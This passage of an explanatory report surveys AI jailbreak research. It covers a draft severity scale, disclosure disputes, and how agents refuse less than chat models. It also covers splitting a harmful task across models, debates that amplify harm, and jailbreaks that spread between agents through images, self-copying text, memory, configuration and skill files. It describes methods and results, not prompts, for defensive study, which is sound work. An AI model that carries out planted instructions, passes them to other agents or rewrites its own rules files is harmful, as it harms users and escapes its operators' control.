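In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four scores.

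- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
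- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

The initial level comes from the sum:

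total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

The one exception is that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. Reviewers can raise the initial level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix was likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with other known problems made it much more dangerous. This discretion is useful because adding the scores can hide an extreme one. A secret, difficult technique that gives experts a powerful new ability could have the same total as an easy, public one that gives them very little.

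According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale include a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. The example at the bottom is a harmless demonstration of SQL injection taken from common tutorials.

Other examples use Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak gets a high rating. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

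This makes sense for Log4Shell, since defenders have the scanners too. It is less reassuring when the tools that can now do the same thing are other AI models. If attackers can get the same dangerous help from several companies' models, jailbreaking any one of them adds little and could get a low rating, even though attackers can do more than they could a year earlier. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so it is useful for deciding how urgently to fix that jailbreak but is a poor measure of the total danger.

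The emphasis on capability gain also favours Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, the jailbreak would score at or near zero on capability gain, which can determine the rating by itself. The rule is reasonable, but it matters who chooses the tools for comparison and who runs the tests.

Resilient Cyber's main criticism is that the scale leaves out context. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can act on a company's live systems. The newsletter compares the scale to CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software vulnerabilities, which measures theoretical severity but not whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal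 agencies. Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the scale, and suggests building on AIVSS, a scoring system from the security organisation OWASP. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges being biased.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes. The main change is that the proposal comes from an industry body instead of one company and its partners. That could help developers use the same terms, but it only partly answers Resilient Cyber's objection, because the Forum's members build the models whose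 jailbreaks the system would grade.

### The dispute over disclosure

Developers can fix a jailbreak only if they hear about it. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that researchers often have no safe way to report one. Looking for jailbreaks usually violates a company's terms of use, and the legal protection companies offer people who report ordinary security flaws may not apply.

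According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bug bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. The agreements also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

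Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, although it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the suspension, and want the company to extend the same terms to weapons-related jailbreaks.

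Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced, among other things, instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The essay suggests that companies may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence, though an understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a further reply.

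The companies have reasons for some of these restrictions. Anyone who learns of a jailbreak before the developer fixes it can use it, so some secrecy protects the public, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The Fable 5 patch gives each side some support, because Anthropic blocked the reported technique within three weeks but the patch also caused more false alarms.

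Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want published grading criteria and programmes that run all year. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and coordinate publication. They model it on CERT/CC, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. Some parts of such a system already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

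Such reports are still needed, even for the best-defended models. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Both writers have a stake in this, since they find jailbreaks themselves and FAR.AI tests models for developers, but this work also gives them direct experience of how companies respond.

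Delaying publication and keeping a jailbreak secret both work best for hosted models. Waiting for a fix before publishing works when the provider can update every user's model. Old copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable even after a fix is released, so waiting never makes publication safe. Secrecy also protects open-weight models less, since an attacker with the weights can remove the model's refusals without knowing the jailbreak.

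### Pausing new releases

A developer can also delay a model's release until its safeguards improve. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent measures as first steps towards rules he wants governments to make binding, including requirements for risk assessment and outside testing. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

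Models that people already use stay available during the pause, so Anthropic still has to patch them. The pause also doesn't bind other companies. FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks for two rival models at an average cost of under $300 each, and attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights, however, can keep a dangerous model from the public only before release.

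## What changes when the model is one agent in a pipeline?

A jailbroken chatbot produces text that someone still has to act on. A jailbroken agent can act immediately, for example by sending an email or running code. In a pipeline such as the planner, worker and checker that prepare a report on train travel in Portugal, this can happen before any reply reaches the user. The pipeline also gives an attacker more places to put instructions.

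### Ways in, and harm before the reply

| Where harmful instructions enter | Who can put them there | Which agent reads them first |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | The planner |
| Retrieved text | Anyone who can edit a page or document that the pipeline looks up | Usually the worker |
| Tool output | Whoever controls the tool or the data it returns | Usually the worker |
| Memory | Anyone whose earlier request or document left an entry there | Any agent that looks up the entry |
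| Messages from other agents | Anyone who has already influenced the sender | The next agent in line |

The checker reads only the finished draft. If the worker has already emailed a stranger, blocking the draft doesn't recall the email. An entry that an attacker plants in memory may also have no effect until a later request causes an agent to retrieve it. By then the original conversation is over, and whoever inspects the new one may find nothing suspicious in it.

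Mia and colleagues therefore distinguish final-response jailbreaks, in which the user receives forbidden content, from unsafe behaviour in a component, such as a harmful plan or tool call, and either can occur without the other.

### Agents refuse less than the chat models inside them

Three studies have compared the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (first released in October 2024 as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*), Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, each with a chat version. In 53 of the tasks, the harm lies in a series of actions, most of them harmless individually. For example, repeatedly guessing the password to someone else's account is harmful, even though helping with one login is ordinary.

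In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 harmful tasks that each require an agent to use two to eight tools, along with chat-only requests on similar subjects. The tools are simulated, so the tasks have no real effects. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested only ten requests, three times each, but examined which of the agent's components affected its vulnerability.

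All three tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table shows what it did when the researchers simply asked, without a jailbreak.

| Study | Released | What the researchers counted | As a chatbot | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | October 2024 | Harmful tasks attempted | 12% | 74% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | October 2024 | Requests not refused | 27.3% | 50.0% |
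| Chiang and colleagues | February 2025 | Runs without any refusal | 0% | 46.7% |

The direction is the same each time, but the gap ranges from 23 to 62 percentage points for one version of one model. Its size evidently depends a lot on the tasks, the agent software and the definition of failure. It also depends on the model. In the *AgentHarm* comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% of chat requests and 88.6% of agent tasks, a much smaller drop than GPT-4o's.

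Jailbreaks raised the attempt rates further. Kumar and colleagues tried four kinds of attack on the tasks each agent had refused, and the GPT-4o agent attempted all 100 tasks under at least one method. Human rewording of the requests was enough for 98. The Llama 3.1 405B agent attempted 10% of the tasks when asked directly and 75% once the attacks were included. The most robust agent, Claude 3 Opus, went from 11% to 41%.

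These figures count attempts, and an attempt may fail. Chiang and colleagues found that their agent clearly refused in 53.3% of runs on imitation websites and completed the harmful task in 33.3%. On real websites it clearly refused in only 10% of runs, but it completed the task in only about 3%, apparently because real pages were too complicated for it. The agent's lack of skill prevented more harm there than its safety training did, and agents have since become much more skilled.

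*AgentHarm* gives partial credit for each correctly completed part of a task, so an agent that complies incompetently scores low. A slightly adapted version of an existing chatbot jailbreak raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 13.5% to 68.7%. Under the jailbreak, the model scored 81.9% on the tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82.0% on harmless versions of the tasks. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, at least on these fairly simple tasks.

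Coding agents show a similar pattern. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the attack success rate by 1.6 on average.

None of the three comparisons covers the frontier models of 2026. Developers have had two years to include agent tasks in safety training, so the gap may well have narrowed.

### Why refusals weaken

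Kumar and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly used short conversations and contained few examples of agent work. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, in which the gap in safety training is a setting rather than a language or cipher.

They also ruled out some simpler explanations. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests made little difference to any model except Gemini 1.5, so a long input wasn't enough by itself. Access to tools wasn't enough either, since models with imitation tools resisted the agent versions of the tasks about as well as the chat versions. That result also suggests that the change in wording wasn't the cause.

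Chiang and colleagues started from the chat model and added the parts of a web agent one at a time.

| Set-up | Runs with a clear refusal |
|---|---|
| Chat model | 100% |
| With the user's goal also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| With actions chosen one step at a time as well | 73.3% |
| With a running record of actions and web pages as well (the full agent) | 53.3% |

Developers put the goal in the system prompt so that the agent doesn't lose track of it, but the system prompt normally contains the operator's rules. Working one step at a time may also hide a task's purpose, since filling in a text box looks harmless whatever the text is for. The software in this test also had a model rephrase the user's request before passing it on. Removing that stage brought back some refusals, and the researchers suspect the rephrasing had made harmful requests sound milder.

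Each set-up had 30 runs, and the first step in the table is a difference of two runs, so the order of the causes is uncertain. The effects also depended on each other, since instructions about the available actions changed nothing until the goal was in the system prompt.

In both browser studies, some agents refused and then carried on with the task. In a chat, a refusal ends the exchange unless the user tries again, but agent software may treat it as one more step and ask for the next action. Kumar and colleagues allowed up to ten steps per task, and their logs include an agent that refused five times before it acted. By the formula for repeated sampling, an agent with a 10% chance of giving in at each step would do so within ten steps about 65% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model that refuses at nearly every step could still give in during most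 tasks.

The models could still recognise these requests. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a plain instruction to refuse malicious tasks, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 82.6%. Having it reason about its tool calls before acting raised refusals from 48.9% to 61.7%. The model seems to have needed prompting to consider whether it should do the task, as well as how to do it.

### Safe replies with unsafe plans

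The studies above mostly measure an agent's overall behaviour. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues also measured the agent's individual parts, using the same Llama-based agent as in their comparison of defences. Another small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose the agent's tools. They gave the agent harmful requests from *AgentHarm* and tried three attacks, one aimed at planning, one at memory, and one that automatically evolves better prompts. They then added Self-Eval, the self-check defence from the earlier comparison.

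| Condition | Harmful final replies | Unsafe plans | Unsafe memory entries | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | – | 32 |
| Planning attack | 11.5% | 91.5% | – | 122 |
| Planning attack, with self-check | 0% | 93.6% | – | 503 |
| Memory attack | 17.3% | – | 93.2% | 33 |
| Memory attack, with self-check | 0% | – | 95.7% | 104 |

The planning attack more than tripled the share of unsafe plans, but the final replies did not show this. Their success rate was slightly lower than with no attack, by one reply in 52. The self-check then stopped every harmful reply but left the plans and the memory unchanged, as one would expect of a check on the reply. An agent can therefore score perfectly on the usual measure while its memory contains planted material. The agent retrieved the planted entries in every condition of the memory test.

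The third attack behaved more like an ordinary jailbreak. It raised harmful replies from 13.5% to 25.0% and unsafe plans only from 26.0% to 35.1%, so the two measures don't always diverge.

An unsafe plan does harm only if the system carries it out, so the risk depends on what the agent can do. A worker that follows the plan step by step, with access to email and a payment card, could finish before the self-check begins. The measure may also be rather sensitive. Mia and colleagues rated 75% of the task-related tool interactions as unsafe even without an attack, perhaps because a search that repeats a harmful request counts as unsafe whatever happens next. The jump from 26% to 91.5% is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it comes from one agent built on small models, and a stronger planner might have refused.

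### Splitting a task into innocent parts

An attacker with access to several models may not need to jailbreak the most capable one. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but harmful one. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult part to a capable model with strong refusals and the easy part to a weaker model that would do it.

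They describe the attacker as choosing a model m and a prompt x at each turn n, in the light of all the earlier replies:

o(n) = m(x)

The attack succeeds if some output o(n) passes a test r for the harmful result (r(o(n)) = 1). This is ordinary misuse when the attacker has only one model. When there are several, each model's safety training applies to its own prompts and replies, while r tests what the attacker ends up with.

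One experiment used 300 test cases, each requiring a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded in none because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% because it wasn't capable enough. When the two models split the task between them, they succeeded in 43%. Splitting the task was not sufficient by itself, since Llama reached only 3% when it did both parts itself. The gain was smaller for Mixtral 8x7B, a weak model that was already fairly capable, which went from 25% alone to 31% with Claude's help.

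The exact rates are rough because GPT-4 judged the programs and another model wrote the test cases. Jones and colleagues made only limited attempts to jailbreak Claude directly, which might have worked as well. Some later results are more modest. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting increased misuse less on cybersecurity questions than on biology questions.

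Claude produced nothing forbidden in these experiments, so by the usual definition nobody jailbroke it. Better refusals wouldn't help, because there was nothing for it to refuse. Its provider could look for suspicious combinations of requests from one account, but would see only the harmless part of the work.

A pipeline routinely does some of this splitting. The planner turns a request into small steps, and the worker may see one step without the original request. If the planner fails to refuse a harmful request, the worker has less information for recognizing the harm than a chatbot given the original request would have. Passing the full request along with each step would restore the context, but it would also lengthen the prompts and expose more agents to whatever the attacker wrote.

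### Trust in messages from other agents

Suppose a web page about Portuguese trains contains a hidden instruction to recommend a certain travel agency. The worker reads the page and writes in its notes that the report should recommend the agency. The checker sees only the worker's note, which is in the usual format and looks like part of the assignment, so it approves the recommendation. This prompt injection breaks no safety policy, but an instruction to do something forbidden could pass through the pipeline in the same way.

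In their survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the weakness behind prompt injection "instruction boundary collapse". A single agent has this weakness when it reads web pages. In a pipeline, each agent also has it when it reads messages from other agents, which are harder to treat with suspicion because following them is often the agent's job. A message also carries no reliable record of where its contents came from, unless the developer adds one. Some attacks exploit this to make each agent pass a harmful instruction on to the next.

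This explains why misplaced trust is likely, but not how often it causes harm in working systems. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues judge that research on prompt safety is well established, while research on the risks of interaction among agents is still largely exploratory.

### Debates that make answers worse

Developers sometimes have several agents debate a question, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. Debate might also catch harmful answers. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, tested this with four debate systems, each built in turn on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. The agents had roles such as supporter, critic or scientist, and debated for up to three rounds before a final agent gave the answer. A judge model scored every message for harm from 1 to 5.

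On plain harmful requests, a single agent averaged 1.22, while the debates' final answers averaged between 1.59 and 2.62, depending on the system. The final answers were more harmful than the single agent's for every combination of model, system and set of requests. On the same plain requests, the most harmful message in each debate averaged between 2.44 and 3.43, but comparing that with a single agent is unfair to the debates. Three agents speaking in three rounds produce up to nine messages, and the worst of nine will usually be worse than one.

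The researchers also measured how often harm spread from the discussion to the answer:

spread = P(final answer scores at least 3 | some message scored at least 3)

This came to between 35% and 65%, so the final agent filtered out a good deal but far from everything. The figure doesn't prove that the earlier message caused the harmful answer, since some requests may be more likely to produce both.

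The agents' roles seem to account for part of the problem. Most agents were already more harmful than the single agent in the first round, before much discussion. Assigning an agent to argue a side or supply technical detail gives it a reason to answer that competes with its reason to refuse. Scores then tended to rise from round to round, but the later rounds include only the debates that hadn't already ended, which may have been the worse ones.

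Qi and colleagues then rewrote the requests to exploit the debate format. The average score of the worst message rose by between 28% and 80%, depending on the system. (These are the smallest and largest increases in the results, although the abstract presents them as before-and-after values.) The spread to the final answer rose to between 72% and 88%.

The rewritten requests also worked on the single agent, raising its average to 2.60, which weakens the case against debate. In eight of the 32 combinations, mostly on one of the two sets of requests, the debate's final answer was less harmful than the single agent's. The system in which two agents exchange ideas and a third combines them averaged 2.78, only slightly worse than the single agent. The evidence suggests that debate doesn't reliably protect against attacks and that some formats make the answers considerably more harmful, but it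 doesn't show that every debate amplifies every attack.

### How much access these attacks need

Almost all of these attacks need only black-box access. The plain requests and reworded tasks in the browser studies are text that any user could type, and Mia and colleagues class all three of their attacks as black-box, although they tested them on open models. The debate attack also requires knowing the agents' roles and speaking order. A company may keep these private, but many pipelines use published frameworks whose default roles anyone can look up.

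Attackers can use open models as tools against hosted ones. Kumar and colleagues tried a fixed GCG string that other researchers had built on smaller models, and it worked on 15 of the 26 tasks that the GPT-4o agent had refused when asked directly. In task splitting, the attacker instead uses an open model to do the part that the hosted model would refuse. Jones and colleagues found that such combinations generally became more effective as either model improved, so a new open-weight release can make an unchanged hosted model more useful to an attacker.

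## How can a jailbreak spread from agent to agent?

An infectious jailbreak spreads from a compromised agent to other agents through their normal communication. It can spread only if the compromised agent's output reaches other agents, if they store or repeat that output, and if they share the weakness that the jailbreak exploits. Any of these conditions can fail in the pipeline that prepares the report on train travel. The worker might describe a malicious web page in its own words and leave out the harmful instruction. The checker might run on a different model, which receives the instruction but doesn't follow it.

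If nothing stops the spread, an attacker has to compromise only one agent, and the attack can reach agents the attacker cannot contact. Each newly compromised agent can compromise others, so the number of compromised agents can grow exponentially. Researchers have produced such outbreaks in simulations since 2024, but there seems to be no publicly documented case of an infectious jailbreak spreading through a real network.

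### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) introduced the idea with a simulated population of chatting agents. Each agent was a copy of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images. Each agent had its own personality, a short record of recent chats and an album of the last ten images it had received. In every round, the software paired the agents at random and made one in each pair the questioner. The questioner picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to its partner. The partner answered and added the image to its own album.

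The researchers altered one image so that questioners would nearly always pick it and both agents would then produce a harmful sentence chosen in advance. This required white-box access to the shared model and to the system that picks images, along with records of chats between similar agents. The agents' ordinary behaviour then spread the image without further action from the researchers.

The researchers put the image in one agent's album in a population of 256 agents. After 16 rounds, about 94% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once, and after 24 nearly all had. When the agents had more varied conversations, the figure at 16 rounds was around 90%. An attacker who compromised one agent per round without any spread would have reached only 32 agents in 32 rounds. Ordinary prompt injections, written as text or inside an image, compromised no agents.

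### When an infection grows and when it dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with two numbers. The infection rate β is the chance that a questioner carrying the image passes it to a partner who doesn't have it. The recovery rate γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for example because newer images push it out of the album. If c(t) is the share of agents carrying the image in round t, then in a large population

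c(t+1) = c(t) + ½ × β × c(t) × (1 − c(t)) − γ × c(t)

The factor ½ reflects that a carrier is the questioner only half the time, and the factor (1 − c(t)) that its partner may already have the image. While carriers are rare, almost no partner has the image yet, so each carrier adds about β/2 new carriers per round and has a chance γ of recovering. The infection therefore grows if β > 2γ and dies out if β ≤ 2γ. If it grows, it levels off when the share of carriers reaches 1 − 2γ/β.

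Suppose 10 agents out of 1,000 carry the image at the start, and the infection rate is 0.8.

| Recovery rate | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 122 carriers | 592 carriers | 750 carriers |
| 0.5 | 3 carriers | 1 carrier | None |

With a recovery rate of 0.1, a carrier keeps the image for ten rounds on average and passes it to about four others early in the outbreak. With a rate of 0.5, it keeps the image for an average of two rounds and passes it to an average of 0.8 others.

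Because of this threshold, defenders can stop the spread without blocking every transmission. If the recovery rate is 0.1, lowering the infection rate from 0.8 to 0.2 is enough, which means blocking three in four transmissions. Defenders can also make agents recover faster. *Agent Smith* left the design of a practical defence open, but *Cowpox* (2025) later proposed spreading a "cure" image to help agents recover.

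An outbreak below the threshold can still do harm before it ends. If each carrier infects 0.8 others on average, the original ten carriers will cause about 40 more infections, and each infected agent may need only one round to do damage. An attacker can also try to build an image that spreads more easily, so a defence that keeps the spread just below the threshold may later fail.

Gu and colleagues tried to speed up recovery by cutting the album from ten images to two. In one version of the attack, this reduced the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 85% to 44%. But the share still reached 90% by about round 24, so the smaller album only slowed the spread.

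In some runs with less visible changes to the image, the image kept spreading even though few agents produced the exact harmful sentence. Many produced something similar, so counting only exact matches probably understated the harm. These runs also show that an agent can pass on an attack without visibly misbehaving.

The paper's title refers to its largest simulation, in which almost all of a million agents were jailbroken before round 32. To save computation, the researchers started this run with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's summary gives the impression that it started from a single agent. According to their model, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds if the image always spread and no agent recovered. The spread would still be fast because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the population. Under the same assumptions, infecting a billion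 agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

### Spread through text

An infection can spread through text alone, without an altered image or white-box access. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) planted instructions in documents, emails and web pages that a pipeline of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo agents had to read. The instructions gave the agents a harmful task, such as showing the user a malicious link, and had each agent repeat them to the next.

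Self-copying mattered most when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation. Instructions without it rarely compromised more than two agents there. Self-copying instructions spread further, although their success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent could read the full history. For stealing data, which required several agents to cooperate, instructions without self-copying worked better in longer pipelines with a shared history. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the text made an already complicated task harder.

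GPT-4o, the stronger model, was not clearly safer than GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the instructions 66% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 more often failed because the model made mistakes. GPT-4o seems to have recognised more of the attacks, but it copied and carried out the others more accurately.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The infection reached everyone within about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. Infecting five times as many agents took little more than twice as long, roughly as one would expect from Gu and colleagues' model.

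This result depended heavily on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score assigned by a language model. An agent that stored an attack but never recalled it couldn't pass it on. The malicious text normally scored about 2 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. The infection took over the towns only when the text also manipulated the score. Xu and colleagues consider the evidence for jailbreaks that target memory limited.

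Lee and Tiwari call their attack prompt injection, but it also counts as a jailbreak when it is used for goals that would break most safety policies, such as spreading malware.

### Spread through files that agents keep

Many agents lose their conversation when a session ends and rely on files for continuity. Some of these files contain the agent's goals or rules, and the software loads them into the system prompt at the start of every session. An attack that gets into such a file can therefore outlast the conversation and gain the authority of the operator's instructions.

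*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which a message gets an agent to change its own configuration file. In later sessions, the agent treats passing the attack on as part of its job. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a similar cycle that uses task files agents read on a schedule. An infected agent can spread the attack by posting its output to a shared channel, without choosing a victim.

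*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread between agents by persuasion. In one set-up, agents exchanged messages in pairs. An agent that adopted an idea had to save it in its files to keep it, because its conversation was wiped before it met new agents. If an agent adopts the idea with probability p at each meeting, the idea can spread exponentially once carriers meet more than 1/p others, or more than five when p = 0.2. As with Gu and colleagues' threshold, each carrier has to infect more than one other agent on average.

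Some ideas survived ten such steps, but many changed as agents restated them or combined them with their existing instructions. For example, a message promoting American dominance turned into one about the computing platform that the agents ran on. The new message still spread but no longer served the original purpose. Versions that agents copied word for word kept their content better.

In *Poisoned Skills* (October 2026), Manjusha and Emani tested a different route, the "skill files" that people download to teach an agent a task. They put a known type of jailbreak into a file and asked seven open-weight models 270 questions across nine forbidden categories. The average attack success rate rose from 0.5% with a harmless file to 45% with the malicious one.

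This experiment tested a single agent, so it doesn't show spread between agents. A skill file containing a jailbreak would reach many agents when people share and reuse it, as infected software does. The study also didn't compare the file with the same jailbreak typed as an ordinary message, so it is unclear how much the file contributed. An automatic judge decided which attempts succeeded, and nobody checked its decisions against human ratings.

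### Network shape

When agents are paired at random, any agent can eventually meet any other. Most real systems have fixed connections, such as a planner that talks to a worker, which then talks to a checker. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared several arrangements of connections. Each agent used Llama 3 8B and had its own memory. One attacker tried to make the others believe false claims about their town, such as which restaurant was best.

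An ordinary GCG-type string lost most of its effect on the agents' memory within about three steps, because agents didn't repeat it when they passed on the false fact. The researchers used white-box access to develop strings that agents would copy along with the fact. The table shows the highest share of questions that the agents answered with the attacker's false fact during 150 rounds.

| Network | No attacker | Ordinary string | Self-copying string |
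|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, all connected | 16.8% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| 20 agents in a line | 13.3% | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| 20 agents around a hub | 14.4% | 20.0% | 38.9% |
| 100 agents, all connected | 13.2% | 32.3% | 85.2% |

The questions were multiple choice, and some agents started with no relevant knowledge, so guessing probably explains the figures recorded without an attacker. Compared with those figures, the ordinary string had little effect when agents were connected in a line or around a hub. The self-copying string worked better in those networks, but much less well than in the fully connected one. In a line, one agent that fails to pass the string on can protect all the agents after it.

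These attacks show how planted text spreads through a network of agents, and a harmful instruction could spread the same way. Despite the paper's title, they are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, because an agent that believes something false about a restaurant doesn't violate a safety policy.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similar bottleneck with six coding agents that shared files and could message each other. The ideas spread much less when the first infected agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass them on. But the researchers had selected these ideas for their success in a fully connected group, so ideas selected for the restricted network might have done better.

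Few studies have examined network shape in other kinds of attack. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) varied the agents' roles, connections and access to each other's memory, but tested only attacks in which a malicious user made the request directly.

### Model diversity

If agents run on different models, an attack that works on one may fail on the next. In Manjusha and Emani's study of seven models, the same file had success rates from 13.7% to 68.9%, depending on the model. In the coding experiments, an idea about AI systems dominating humans spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and an open Qwen model, but not among those based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for whale conservation, spread more widely, so safety training probably explains part of the difference.

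Gu and colleagues' equation gives a rough idea of how much diversity a network needs. If only a share s of the agents can catch the infection, a carrier's partner is vulnerable with probability s, and the infection grows only if

s × β > 2γ

With an infection rate of 0.8 and a recovery rate of 0.1, the share of vulnerable agents has to be 25% or less to stop the outbreak. Splitting the agents evenly between two models wouldn't be enough, because the attack could still spread within the vulnerable half.

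An attacker may also be able to prepare for several models at once. Gu and colleagues tested a population in which half the agents used LLaVA-1.5 and half used InstructBLIP, another open model. An image built using both models infected almost all the agents of each type. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such images rarely transfer to models they weren't built with, so a mix of models should help more if the attacker can't inspect some of them.

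### How realistic are the simulations?

*Agent Smith* gave the attacker several advantages. In most runs, all the agents shared one open model, met at random and sent stored images to each other every round. The model dates from 2023, and no classifier screened what the agents sent. Compressing or resizing images, as real software often does, may do little to stop the attack. An image built to withstand such changes, with more visible alterations, still infected about 90% of the agents.

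Lee and Tiwari used commercial models, but replaced the first townsperson's instructions instead of having an outsider break in. In *Mind Viruses*, the researchers also wrote the first agent's instructions, then refined them over several generations by keeping the versions that spread best. Even so, the effects were often limited. In 20 trials of the AI-dominance idea with Gemini agents, infected agents often wrote files to preserve or spread it, but tried to contact the surrounding computer system in only one trial. Adding a short warning about such ideas to the agents' system prompts almost completely stopped the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the danger "real but currently limited".

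*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) used a more realistic system of six agents, designed to resemble one in commercial use. Prompt injections by 14 routes succeeded 31.2% of the time without special defences and 4.2% with them. These rates are the share of attacks that succeeded, so they can't be compared directly with the near-total infections in *Agent Smith*, which are the share of agents eventually reached. They do suggest that attacks on a realistic system often fail.

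A jailbreak can also spread to only a few agents in a short pipeline. With three agents, the main danger is that a single harmful instruction reaches one with powerful tools. Exponential spread matters more in large, open networks such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak, according to Papadopoulos and colleagues.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

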